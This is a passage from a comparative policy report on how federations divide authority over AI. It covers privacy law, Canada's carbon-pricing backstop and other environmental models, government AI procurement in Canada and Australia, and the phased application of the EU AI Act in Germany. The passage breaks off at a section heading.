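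National control also means that a gap in the national law affects the whole country. Brazil's law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by software, but it doesn't require the reviewer to be human. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. A state that wanted to guarantee its residents a human reviewer would now have to argue that the guarantee was a consumer rule, not a data protection rule.

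The gap is wider for policing. The national law leaves the use of personal data for public security and criminal investigation to a separate statute, which Congress does not appear to have passed. Meanwhile, state police forces are buying facial recognition. Before the 2022 amendment, a state legislature could have tried to write the missing privacy rules for its own police, but now it would have to defend them as rules about policing.

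### State and cantonal bodies in Australia, India and Switzerland

Australia, India and Switzerland each have a national privacy law for business, but they treat their states' and cantons' public bodies differently.

Australia's national Privacy Act covers national agencies and most companies with a turnover above three million Australian dollars. It expressly allows state privacy laws, and each state sets the privacy rules for its own hospitals, schools and police. New South Wales has had a privacy statute for its public bodies since 1998, while Western Australia passed its first in 2024 and South Australia still relies on a cabinet instruction. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the national Act must disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or largely make, decisions that significantly affect people. A private hospital in Sydney that uses triage software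 will have to comply, but a state hospital there will not unless New South Wales adopts a similar rule.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 applies to both companies and state governments. States can process personal data without consent to provide benefits and services. The Union can exempt public bodies from much of the Act, but state governments cannot. The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, so it does little to restrict companies from training models on public posts. It also gives people no right to an explanation of an automated decision. The Union can require the largest data users to check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights, but they owe this duty more to the regulator than to the people affected. Under rules from November 2025, most of the Act's duties were to begin 18 months later.

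Switzerland's national data protection law covers companies and national bodies, while each canton has its own law for cantonal and municipal bodies. A private business usually does not violate the national law by using information that people have made public, unless they have objected. If software alone makes an important decision for the business, it must normally tell the person affected and have a human review the decision on request. A patient at a private clinic in Zurich has that right under national law, but her rights at the cantonal hospital depend on cantonal law.

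| Federation | Law for most private companies | Law for state, provincial or cantonal bodies | Training on personal data from public web pages | Decisions made by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | National, or provincial in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia | Provincial | Usually needs consent, which regulators interpret differently | Explanation and review in Quebec |
| Australia | National | State | Needs consent if the information is sensitive | Disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026 |
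| India | National | National | Outside the law if people published the data themselves | No individual right |
| Brazil | National | National | Possible without consent if the company's interests justify it | Review on request, not necessarily by a human |
| Germany | EU | EU, with national and Länder detail | Possible without consent if the company's interests justify it | Prohibited for serious decisions, with exceptions |
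| Switzerland | National | Cantonal | Usually allowed unless the person objects | Notice, and human review on request |

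## Environmental regulation as a model of national minimum standards

Canada's national privacy law gives way to similar provincial laws. Canada prices industrial carbon emissions in much the same way. Each province can run its own pricing system, and the national one is a backstop that applies only where a province's rules fall below a set minimum. Other federations let their states exceed a national environmental rule, depart from it in either direction, or carry it out themselves. Governments could copy any of these designs for AI, and some have run long enough to show where they fail.

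### Canada's carbon-price backstop

The Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act of 2018 has two parts. Under the first, households paid a charge on fuels such as petrol and natural gas, until Mark Carney set it to zero soon after he became prime minister in March 2025. The second, which still operates, makes large industrial plants pay for some of their emissions. Industrial carbon pricing covers about 40% of Canada's emissions, according to *One Federation, Many Prices* (Rivers, 2026).

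In most provinces, each plant gets an emissions limit that depends on how much it produces. Ontario, for example, allows gold producers 7.21 tonnes of carbon dioxide per kilogram of gold, so a plant that makes 1,000 kilograms can emit 7,210 tonnes without paying. If it emits 8,000 tonnes, it has to cover the other 790 by paying the province an official price per tonne, known as the headline price, or by buying credits from plants that stayed under their limits.

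A province can weaken this system without changing the official price. If it sets lenient emissions limits, most plants earn credits and few need to buy them, so credits become cheap and plants have little reason to invest in cleaner equipment.

The national minimum, called the benchmark, therefore includes a test of supply and demand as well as a headline price. National officials forecast whether, at the minimum price, plants will need more credits each year than the system supplies. If they will, credits should trade close to the headline price. In the 2022 assessment, a province had to pass this test for every year from 2023 to 2030, according to the Government of Canada's *Discussion paper*. The benchmark also sets out which emissions a province must price and what it must publish, and bans refunds that cancel the price.

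If a province falls short and talks fail, the environment minister may recommend that the cabinet impose the national system. The cabinet does so by adding the province to a schedule of the Act (Canada Gazette, 2023). The national system then stays in place until the next scheduled assessment, and the money it raises goes back to the province. The system currently applies in Manitoba, Prince Edward Island, Yukon and Nunavut. A province can also ask for it, which spares a small government the work of designing its own.

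Rivers considers the design elegant in theory but thinks the supply-and-demand test is a poor way to enforce it. Officials run the test on an economic model that groups individual plants into representative firms, and they do not publish the inputs or results. A province that fails can blame the model's assumptions, and outsiders cannot check who is right. Rivers argues that this encourages provinces to submit weak systems and negotiate.

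### Alberta and Saskatchewan fall short

Alberta froze its headline carbon price at $95 a tonne in May 2025, although the national schedule required it to rise by $15 a year, according to Blakes' *Implementation of the Canada-Alberta MOU*. Saskatchewan cut its industrial carbon price to zero the same year. In November, the national government promised to apply the backstop "promptly and transparently" wherever a system fell below an updated benchmark (Government of Canada, *Strengthening carbon markets*, 2025). The next month, Alberta let companies avoid fees by investing in their own emissions projects and let some smaller companies leave the system. The market price of Alberta's credits fell as low as $17.

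The national government did not apply the backstop to either province. Julie Dabrusin, the environment minister, said the government had held back in Alberta to show co-operation and did not want to be "tied up in courts", according to paNOW's *Feds didn't push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026).

Carney instead negotiated with Alberta's premier, Danielle Smith. Under their May 2026 agreement, the headline price will reach $115 in 2030, down from $170 in the old national schedule, and $140 in 2040. The national government adopted the lower prices for the whole country, effective the same day, according to ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026). In return, Alberta promised gradually tighter emissions limits and, from 2030, a minimum price for credits, according to the Prime Minister of Canada.

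Michael Bernstein, who heads the climate policy group Clean Prosperity, told The Canadian Press that the deal was weaker on paper but stronger in reality, because he had never expected the old plan to work. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, objected that Carney had made an exception for one province and weakened the system everywhere else. Bernstein has a point about Alberta, where a headline price of $170 would have meant little with credits at $17. But the evidence from other provinces supports Donner. In November 2026 Ontario cited the lower national minimum when it proposed cutting industrial carbon charges by $800 million over five years. Ontario estimated in its notice that the cut would add about 0.9 million tonnes of emissions in 2030 (Findlay (2026), in *SCOOP*). Saskatchewan's premier, Scott Moe, said Alberta's agreement did not bind his province (Osman (2026), in *Saskatchewan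 isn't bound by the carbon price Ottawa set with Alberta*).

The national government has proposed a stricter version of the supply-and-demand test that would also count credits companies have saved from earlier years. According to modelling by the Canadian Climate Institute, a research organisation, a province could pass the proposed tests and still not deliver the expected emissions cuts. The institute wants the benchmark to require a minimum market price for credits, and Rivers proposes a similar price floor. If a province publishes the market price, anyone can check it, so the province would find it harder to dispute a failing result. A new benchmark was due by the end of 2026 but does not appear to have been published by early December.

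Even with a clearer test, the minister could still choose not to act. Saskatchewan's carbon price of zero was below the minimum under any interpretation, yet the federal government did not impose the backstop.

### The limit on national reach

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the carbon-pricing law in 2021 under the national concern test, partly because Parliament had confined it to a minimum price. Two years later, the court ruled against a broader environmental law, the Impact Assessment Act of 2019. The Act had to rest on subjects that Parliament controls, such as fisheries.

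The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the part of the Act that covered projects national authorities carry out or finance on federal land or abroad (Supreme Court of Canada, *Case in Brief*, 2023). The other part covered "designated projects", such as large mines and dams, many of which the provinces regulate. Five of the seven judges held that this part exceeded Parliament's powers because it was not aimed at regulating effects within national jurisdiction and defined those effects too broadly (Lexpert, *Majority of Supreme Court finds Federal Impact Assessment Act largely unconstitutional*).

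The problem was that the national government could judge a whole project because of its small effect on something under national control. If a mine threatened a few fish, Parliament could protect the fish. But the Act also let national decision-makers reject the mine on grounds that *Supreme Court of Canada Finds Impact Assessment Act Unconstitutional* (Powell, Pike and colleagues, 2023) describes as insufficiently connected to adverse federal effects. A national AI law could fail in the same way. Parliament can regulate the network that carries a tutoring program into an Ontario school, but that power would hardly entitle a national regulator to decide whether the program is good for pupils.

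Parliament narrowed the Act in 2024 and may soon change it again. Bill C-39, which would overhaul national environmental reviews, has passed the House of Commons and awaits Senate consideration (Meyer, 2026, *Carney's Bill C-39 passes in House. What is it?*).

### Stricter states in Brazil, and deviation in Germany

Brazil's national law of 1995 allowed companies to use white asbestos under safety controls. Rio de Janeiro banned asbestos in 2001, and São Paulo did so in 2007 after the Supreme Federal Court had struck down its first ban. When the court reconsidered the question in August 2017, five of the nine judges taking part found the national permission unconstitutional, one vote short of the six needed to bind the whole country. The court still upheld São Paulo's ban. In November, when it ruled on Rio's law, the court declared the national permission unconstitutional, with binding effect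 across the country.

The asbestos cases are a strong argument for letting states go further than the national rule. Rio's legislators had acted on the danger 16 years before the court settled the matter. But states with an interest in weaker rules can also try to use the freedom to differ. Goiás, which has the country's only asbestos mine, passed a law in 2019 that let the mine keep producing for export.

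Since 2006, Germany's Basic Law has let the Länder deviate from national laws on a few subjects, including nature conservation, water and regional planning. A Land can make its rule stricter or weaker. The newer law prevails in that Land, so the national parliament can override a deviation by legislating again, and the Land can then deviate again. New national laws on these subjects normally take effect at least six months after publication, to give the Länder time to respond.

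A Land cannot, however, deviate from national rules on protected species or from national water rules on hazardous substances and industrial facilities. It must also comply with EU law.

Bavaria first used this power to weaken a rule. National water law requires protected strips five metres wide along rivers in open country, but Bavaria relied on voluntary agreements with farmers. It made the strips compulsory in 2019, after about 1.7 million voters signed a petition to protect bees and other wildlife. A national rule is therefore a minimum standard only where the constitution or EU law prevents the Länder from deviating from it.

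### Australia's accreditation and India's state boards

A mining company in Australia often needs two environmental approvals, one from the state and one from the national government, which protects World Heritage sites, threatened species and other listed matters. National reforms passed in November 2025 make it easier to combine the two. The national minister can accredit a state's approval process if it meets new national environmental standards, and the state's decision then counts for both governments. National officials keep the final say on the water impacts of large coal and gas projects.

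Supporters argue that a single decision saves time without lowering the standard. The main objection is that states earn royalties from the mines they would be approving. The national government can withdraw a state's accreditation, but Canada's experience suggests it would hesitate to do this to an important state.

In India, water is a state subject, so the national parliament passed the Water Act of 1974 at the request of several states, under Article 252 of the constitution. State pollution control boards issue permits and inspect factories. They can set stricter limits than the national ones, but not weaker ones. If a state board ignores national directions, the national government can have the Central Pollution Control Board take over some of the state board's work.

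This gives India strict rules on paper, but many boards cannot enforce them. In 2024 about half of the boards' posts were vacant. A test of equivalence based only on the law would not detect this weak enforcement.

| Federation | Can a state or province be stricter? | Can it be weaker? | What the national level can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, carbon pricing | Yes | No | Impose the national system |
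| Brazil, environment | Often | No, if the national general rules are valid | Challenge the state law in court |
| Germany, deviation subjects | Yes | Yes, outside the protected parts | Pass a newer law |
| Australia, accredited approvals | Yes, under its own law | No | Withdraw accreditation |
| India, water pollution | Yes | No | Give directions or take over a board's work |

### Whether divided authority makes pollution worse

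A river carries pollution out of the territory that produced it. A local government that cleans up a river near its downstream border pays for the work, but most of the benefit goes to people across the border. Dividing a river among more governments should therefore make it dirtier, at least near their borders.

Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2017) tested this on Brazilian rivers in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*. They combined thousands of water quality measurements from more than 300 monitoring stations with maps of the country's counties (*municípios*). Their main measure was biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use to break down sewage and other organic waste. Counties influence it through sanitation and decisions about where people can build.

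The economists compared the same river before and after county borders changed, because rivers that cross many borders differ in other ways from rivers that cross few. Brazil had about 4,500 counties in 1991 and about 5,500 in 2000, as districts broke away to form their own governments. A monitoring station that had been far from any border could end up just upstream of a new one, and the same stretch of river could pass through two counties one year and three a few years later.

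They found that pollution rises at an increasing rate as a river approaches the border where it leaves a county. An early version of the paper put the average increase at 2.3% per kilometre, and at 18.6% per kilometre over the last five kilometres. The pattern breaks at the border, where the next county has its own residents to protect. One would expect this if counties tolerate more pollution where it will harm their neighbours.

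Counties do not split at random, however. A fast-growing district may both seek independence and produce more sewage. But growth alone would not easily explain why pollution builds up just before a river leaves a county, so the finding about borders is fairly convincing. Overall, though, the early version found that creating more counties had almost no net effect on water quality, because other effects of smaller governments, possibly including larger local budgets, offset the damage at the borders.

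National targets can reduce pollution at internal borders. In *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015), Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao studied China, which is not a federation but leaves much environmental enforcement to local officials. In the mid-2000s the central government made these officials' promotions depend partly on cutting certain kinds of water pollution. Those kinds then fell at provincial borders, but heavy metals, which had no target, did not. A national minimum can reduce the harms it covers, but officials may do little about those it leaves out.

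The measurements also have to be reported truthfully. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution board in nearly 500 factories. For about half of the factories, the board assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

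### Where the comparison with AI holds

Officials can measure a factory's emissions in tonnes, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but harm from AI has no common unit. A hospital's triage software might wrongly delay care for a small share of patients, while a chatbot might encourage one teenager to harm himself, and no way of weighing one harm against the other would satisfy everyone. Canadian governments cannot agree on how strict a carbon price is, even though they can measure emissions in tonnes and prices in dollars, so they would probably argue more about AI.

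Many AI deployments, like factories, stay in one place. A warehouse in Melbourne that uses software to set workers' targets has an address, a manager and injury records. An inspector can visit it, and a weak rule in Victoria mainly affects workers there.

An AI model, by contrast, can spread to every province once a company in one of them publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. This is an extreme form of the river problem, since nearly all the possible victims live outside the province that decides whether to allow the release. Tightening the rules later would not help much, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Canada can still reduce the total damage from carbon emissions by raising its carbon price after a bad year.

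Some services fall between these two cases. A company in one state might sell voice-cloning software that criminals use mostly to defraud people in other states. Its home state gets the jobs and taxes, so it has the same reason to be lenient as a Brazilian county has near the point where a river flows out of it.

### A sketch of an AI backstop

A backstop is therefore best suited to AI that is used in a particular place and that the national parliament already has the power to regulate. Software that manages workers in Australia is a good candidate because New South Wales has passed a law on its safety, most other states have no equivalent, and the national parliament can regulate how companies treat their employees.

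The list of national minimum requirements could be short. A company would have to assess the software for safety risks before using it, keep records of the targets it sets, let inspectors see how it works, and report serious injuries linked to it. A state could require more. China's experience with heavy metals is a reason to choose the national requirements carefully and revise them often.

The test of equivalence should cover workplaces as well as statutes. Every year, a national regulator could send auditors to a random sample of warehouses in each state to check whether they met the minimum. As in Gujarat, the regulator would choose the auditors and pay them from a common fund. A state would pass if, say, 90% of its sampled warehouses complied, and the regulator would publish the results. Canada's government already pays for some outside scrutiny. It hired the Canadian Climate Institute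 to assess the provinces' carbon-pricing systems, according to the institute's *2024 Independent Assessment of Carbon Pricing Systems* (2025).

Parliament would have to pass the reserve rule in advance and fund the staff to enforce it. A state that failed the test might get six months to improve. After that, the national rule would apply automatically unless Parliament voted to stop it. This reverses Canada's arrangement, in which the federal government doesn't act unless a minister decides to confront a province. A government could still persuade Parliament to vote for a delay, but it would have to do so in public.

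The design would not cover state government departments, because the corporations power would not reach them. The test would also not work for an online chatbot. A company usually offers the same one everywhere, so a state with no rules would score as well as its strictest neighbour.

Waiting to see which states fall short would be too risky for frontier models, so the national parliament would do better to apply one testing rule everywhere from the start. It could borrow from Germany's deviation power by listing the parts of the rule that no state may weaken, such as tests of whether a model can help someone develop biological weapons. States would remain free to regulate how hospitals, schools and employers use the models that pass.

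## Government purchasing and use of AI

A national minimum based on Australia's corporations power would not cover state hospitals, schools or police forces, so each state has to control AI in those places itself. This is easier than regulating private business because the state is the customer. It can refuse to buy a product, put conditions in the contract and tell its own staff how to use what it buys.

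### Who sets the rules for a government's purchases

A government needs little constitutional authority to decide what it buys. Canada's constitution gives the provinces control of their own offices and hospitals, and a provincial cabinet can usually bind its ministries with an internal directive, without asking the legislature. The federal Parliament influences provincial purchases mostly indirectly, for example by requiring licences for medical devices, including some software. In Australia, a national law dictating how states run their tenders could conflict with the High Court's rule that the national parliament may not stop the states from functioning as governments.

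Brazil is the clearest exception. Article 22 of its constitution lets Congress set general rules on public contracts for every level of government, which it last did in a 2021 statute. In 2016 the Supreme Federal Court struck down a Mato Grosso do Sul law that required companies bidding for state contracts to produce a certificate that they had not violated consumer rights, holding that only Congress could add such a general condition. A state that demanded an AI audit certificate from every software bidder would risk the same result, but a state hospital could still specify how accurate its triage software must be.

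In Germany, EU procurement law applies to the larger contracts of the national government, the Länder and municipalities. Buyers must treat bidders from all member countries equally, and their requirements must relate to what they are buying. A hospital in Munich could ask for test results from an independent laboratory, but it would have to accept equivalent results from a laboratory in Lyon.

Governments also limit each other's purchasing by agreement. Under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement of 2017, the national, provincial and territorial governments promised not to favour local suppliers in most larger contracts, including hospital contracts. The agreement does not specify which safety tests a buyer should require. Swiss cantons went further and drafted a common procurement agreement alongside the national statute, so suppliers face similar procedures in Bern and Zurich.

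A national government can also attach conditions to the money it gives states or provinces. Section 96 of Australia's constitution lets the national parliament fund a state on whatever terms it thinks fit. Canada cuts its health payments to any province that lets doctors charge patients extra for insured care. Either country could make safety testing of hospital AI a condition of health funding, though neither appears to have done so. A province could refuse the condition if it was willing to lose the money.

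### Canada's national directive

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the national civil service, first issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The current version dates from June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers about 97 national institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the armed forces. The directive applies to systems a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older systems it has significantly modified.

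Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies even to a program that only summarises a benefit claim for an officer. This is much wider than Quebec's privacy rule for business, which a company can avoid by having an employee make the final decision. The directive excludes research, simple calculations and chatbots that only point people to a web page. It also excludes national security systems, although the government wants departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

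The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before putting a system into use. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, which determines the department's other duties. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The department must also tell people about the automation before deciding their case, and reassess the system when its function changes.

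No regulator can fine a department for skipping these steps. The Treasury Board can use its ordinary powers over the civil service to discipline the people responsible. Someone who has lost a benefit can ask the Federal Court to review the decision, but would normally have to show that it was unfair or unreasonable. The missing assessment would at most be evidence of that. A department that cannot comply can ask an internal review board for an exception.

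The directive does not bind provinces, because the Treasury Board has no authority over their civil services. A hospital in Toronto, for example, does not have to follow it.

### Ontario's Act and directive

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* covers the province's wider public sector. The cabinet brought sections 1 to 16 into force on 29 January 2025, according to *Order in Council 361/2025*. These include sections 5 and 6, which require a public body to tell people how it uses AI, manage the risks and have a person oversee the system.

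But these duties apply only to bodies that a regulation names, and the cabinet has not named any. According to the law firm Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), the province filed two regulations under the Act in March 2026, neither on AI. In September the OECD's policy database entry, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026), still treated AI regulations as a future possibility, and none appears to have followed. Christopher Parsons of the province's privacy regulator called the Act "no more than an empty shell", according to Urosevic (2026), in *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns*. That is a fair description of the Act's AI provisions, but it is no longer quite true of those on cyber security. Since July 2026, hospitals, universities and school boards have had to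 assess their defences every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to the Government of Ontario's guide, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*.

AI regulations would still give patients few new remedies. Under section 13, a decision remains valid even if the public body broke the Act in making it. Section 12 prevents the Act from creating a duty of care that someone could sue over.

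The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive*, which took effect in December 2024, applies to ministries and provincial agencies but not to hospitals or universities. A ministry must explain what problem an AI system is meant to solve, assess the risks, apply controls in proportion to them and keep monitoring. It must also disclose when AI helps decide someone's claim. The directive sets no penalties and creates no new right of appeal, and a cabinet committee can grant exemptions.

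The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that ministries were not always following the province's AI directive, which calls for testing on people who represent the population. The ministry responsible for AI had bought a facial recognition service that will check the identity of people who want government services online. One of the vendor's tests used 214 people, which the vendor itself reported was too few, and the ministry had not addressed the problem by November 2025. Only 3% of provincial staff had taken the ministry's course on responsible AI. The auditor can only recommend changes, but the ministry accepted all five recommendations addressed to it.

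### Australia's framework and the New South Wales process

The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (Australian Government, 2024), agreed on by Australia's governments, applies eight ethical principles to public services and includes advice for governments on managing risk, data and purchases. Under the framework, buyers should consider asking for proof of performance testing throughout a system's life and for a supplier able to help investigate when something goes wrong. They should also avoid becoming so dependent on one supplier that they cannot leave.

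Australia's framework contains no penalties, and each government writes its own rules to fit its own laws. Version 1.0 still appears to be current. The Australian Department of Finance released an earlier draft that was intended to make the standard of risk assessment similar everywhere and reduce duplicated work, but the governments got common principles without a common form. The national government's policy for its own agencies reached version 2.0 in December 2025 and requires them to keep a register of AI uses and assess the risky ones, according to the professional body ACS (2025).

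New South Wales had already made AI assessments mandatory in 2022, the first government in the world to do so, according to the national framework. The original form took more than 40 hours to complete. Its replacement starts with 16 questions about matters such as the system's autonomy and the data it uses, and takes about 15 minutes, according to Digital NSW, the state's digital agency. Agencies used to rate the risk themselves, but the new form calculates it from their answers. Riskier systems then get a longer examination. A public chatbot that helps people apply for services would count as high risk and need privacy, security and legal reviews, according to the NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*.

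The short form makes agencies more likely to assess small projects. But the team that wants the system also answers the questions, so an optimistic answer could keep a risky system out of the longer assessment.

A New South Wales policy from August 2026 requires agencies to register every AI use and refer high-risk and critical-risk ones to an AI Review Committee, according to Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*. The committee only advises, so the agency makes the final decision. The policy is not mandatory for councils, universities or suppliers. The state's Audit Office recommended that agencies finish all required assessments by 30 June 2027, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

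| Instrument | Current version | Who must follow it for AI | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | June 2025 | About 97 national institutions | Internal discipline, no fine |
| Ontario's Act | In force since January 2025, without AI regulations | Nobody yet | Decisions remain valid |
| Ontario's directive | December 2024 | Ministries and provincial agencies | No stated penalty |
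| Australia's national framework | Version 1.0, June 2024 | Nobody directly | None |
| New South Wales's AI policy | August 2026 | State agencies | Internal action, with audits of some agencies |

### A child protection report in Victoria

Privacy law can provide the enforcement that these instruments lack. In Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences. The report described a doll as a sign that the parents were providing suitable toys, although the father had reportedly used the doll for sexual purposes. The worker had also typed sensitive details about the family into ChatGPT.

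Victoria's information commissioner found, in an investigation published in September 2024, that the worker's department had failed to take the reasonable steps state privacy law requires to keep personal information accurate and secure. The inaccurate report had not changed the outcome for the child. But the problem went beyond one careless worker, since nearly 900 of the department's employees had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023.

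The regulator ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff from November 2024 until November 2026. It did not need an AI statute to give that order, and Australia's national privacy regulator could not have given it to a state agency.

### What private buyers receive

A company that improves its software to win a government contract will often sell the improved version to everyone, since maintaining two versions costs money. A contract's other protections usually apply only to the buyer. Ontario's agreement with Microsoft, for example, keeps what provincial staff type into the Copilot chatbot in Canada and away from other organisations, but it does not extend that protection to private businesses in the province that use Copilot. The agreement often did not cover the staff's own AI use either. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, 94% of their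 use of popular generative AI websites between April and August 2025 was on sites other than Copilot.

Ontario has more influence when private buyers choose from its list of approved vendors. The province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, which listen to medical appointments and write the notes. Doctors and other health professionals can buy from the list, including the many family doctors who run their own practices. They can also buy elsewhere, but official approval is a strong recommendation to a doctor who has no time to test software.

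The recommendation was weak evidence of a product's quality, because a vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and bias and still have enough points to pass. Accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a vendor's score and controls against bias for 2%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. The weight given to an Ontario presence also seems to conflict with the internal trade agreement, unless an exception applies.

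Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a referral to therapy that nobody had mentioned. Evaluators did not watch the vendors produce the notes, so a vendor could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

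The two recordings are enough to show that the province knew about serious errors and approved the products anyway. They are too few to rank the products, and doctors are supposed to check the notes. Still, a minimum score for accuracy would have benefited every doctor buying from the list.

### One triage tool, three provinces

Suppose a company sells public hospitals in Toronto, Vancouver and Montreal triage software that relies on patients' spoken descriptions. Most of the work it has to repeat for each hospital involves privacy, security and ordinary contracting. None of the three hospitals has to complete the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the AI duties in Ontario's Act do not yet apply to the Toronto hospital.

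| Assessment | Does it repeat? | What the company can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| National medical device licence, if the tool needs one | No | The licence |
| Independent audit of the company's security | Not if all three hospitals accept the same standard | The audit report |
| Privacy impact assessment | Yes, under each province's law | The description of what data the tool collects and where it goes |
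| Security check of the hospital's own network | Yes | Technical documents |
| Accuracy and bias tests | Partly | Results from a shared set of recordings |
| Contract terms on incidents and records | Yes | Standard clauses, if the provinces agree on them |

Some of this repetition is wasteful, because nobody is safer when the company describes the same data flows on three forms. But the Montreal hospital needs its own accuracy tests, because a tool that works well in English may fail in French. All three hospitals should check how the tool ranks deaf patients and people with strong accents, and they could share one good set of recordings for much of that testing.

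In Australia, the same company would probably face more questions specific to AI. A public hospital in Sydney would have to put the tool through the New South Wales process, and hospitals in Melbourne and Brisbane would follow their own states' guidance. Many of the questions would overlap because all three states have agreed to the same principles.

### Naglie's case for portable compliance

Harvey Naglie (2026) warns in *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, that provinces are writing purchasing and privacy rules separately, so small companies will have to build to several specifications to sell across Canada. Naglie, a former policy adviser in Ontario's finance ministry, wants suppliers to do this work only once.

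One proposal would set a national baseline of core protections without requiring identical rules. Common templates for risk assessments and incident reports would let a company prepare one set of documents and use it in every province. Provinces would also recognise each other's assessments when they buy AI systems. Governments would agree on which harms to prevent and what redress to offer, but leave companies to choose the model and the technical design.

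The Committee on Internal Trade, in which the national, provincial and territorial governments already meet, would run the scheme. Naglie admits that such committees tend to drift, so he would give this one deadlines, a public work plan and a link to the officials who write purchasing rules. The national government could also make some of its funding conditional on provinces adopting the common standards.

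Stevenson and da Mota's *Canada Cannot Compete on AI Regulation, but It Can Coordinate It*, which proposes mutual recognition between countries, reports that more than 98% of Canada's technology firms are small or micro-sized and 85% have fewer than ten employees. Firms this small can hardly spare anyone to fill in forms. But Naglie gives no figures for what the duplication between provinces costs, and his main example of a purchasing regime is the Ontario Act, whose AI duties do not yet apply to anyone. His memo is more convincing as advice to agree on templates before the provinces write their rules than as a description of existing damage.

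The main argument against portable compliance is that each buyer answers to its own voters, courts and regulators. If a triage tool harms a patient in Vancouver, the hospital cannot defend itself by saying that Ontario approved the tool. In Australia, Victoria's regulator held the department responsible for the use of ChatGPT, not the company that made it. Canada's provinces also have different privacy laws, and Quebec would probably see national funding conditions as an intrusion on its authority. Australia's governments accepted this separate accountability when they agreed on shared principles and left each government free to write its own rules.

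Ontario's approval of AI scribes is a further reason for caution about mutual recognition, which works well only if the first assessment is good. If other provinces had been required to recognise Ontario's approvals, doctors in Halifax and Calgary would have received the same poor recommendations.

Canada's way of buying medicines is a better model. Canada's Drug Agency reviews the evidence on a new drug for every province except Quebec, which has its own reviewer, and each government then decides whether to pay for it. The provinces could do the same for hospital AI by commissioning one demanding set of tests and publishing the results. Suppliers would avoid most of the repeated work, and each hospital would still decide whether to buy a tool that passed.

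## Who enforces the rules, with Germany as the main case

Common tests for hospital AI would help only if somebody checked that suppliers and hospitals acted on the results. Germany divides such checks among many authorities. The EU writes most of the rules on AI, the national parliament decides which authorities enforce them, and the sixteen Länder do a large part of the enforcement. In 2026 the Länder tried to hand much of that work to the national government, which refused.

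### The parts of the EU AI Act and their dates

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply at different times. It bans a few practices, such as indiscriminately scraping images of faces from the internet to build a facial recognition database. It also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Its longest part covers high-risk systems. A company that sells one must assess and reduce the risks, document how the system works and design it so that a person can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must provide that oversight.

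A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as grading students, choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness or assisting the police. In Germany, this distinction helps determine which authority supervises a system.

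| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Who enforces it in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | German authorities |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Mainly German authorities |
| High-risk purposes in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Mainly German authorities |
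| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | German authorities |

The EU had planned to start the high-risk duties in August 2026 and August 2027, but in July 2026 it postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay gives German authorities time to hire and train inspectors. Until December 2027, a school will not breach the Act if it lets software grade essays without a teacher checking the grades. The Act's bans still apply during the delay, so schools generally may not use software to infer pupils' emotions.

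The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or three percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A German authority that suspects a problem in a model can ask the Commission to act, but cannot fine the developer under these rules. The dispute between the Länder and the national government therefore largely did not involve frontier models. It was about the AI that schools, banks, factories and police forces use.

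### How Germany divided the supervision

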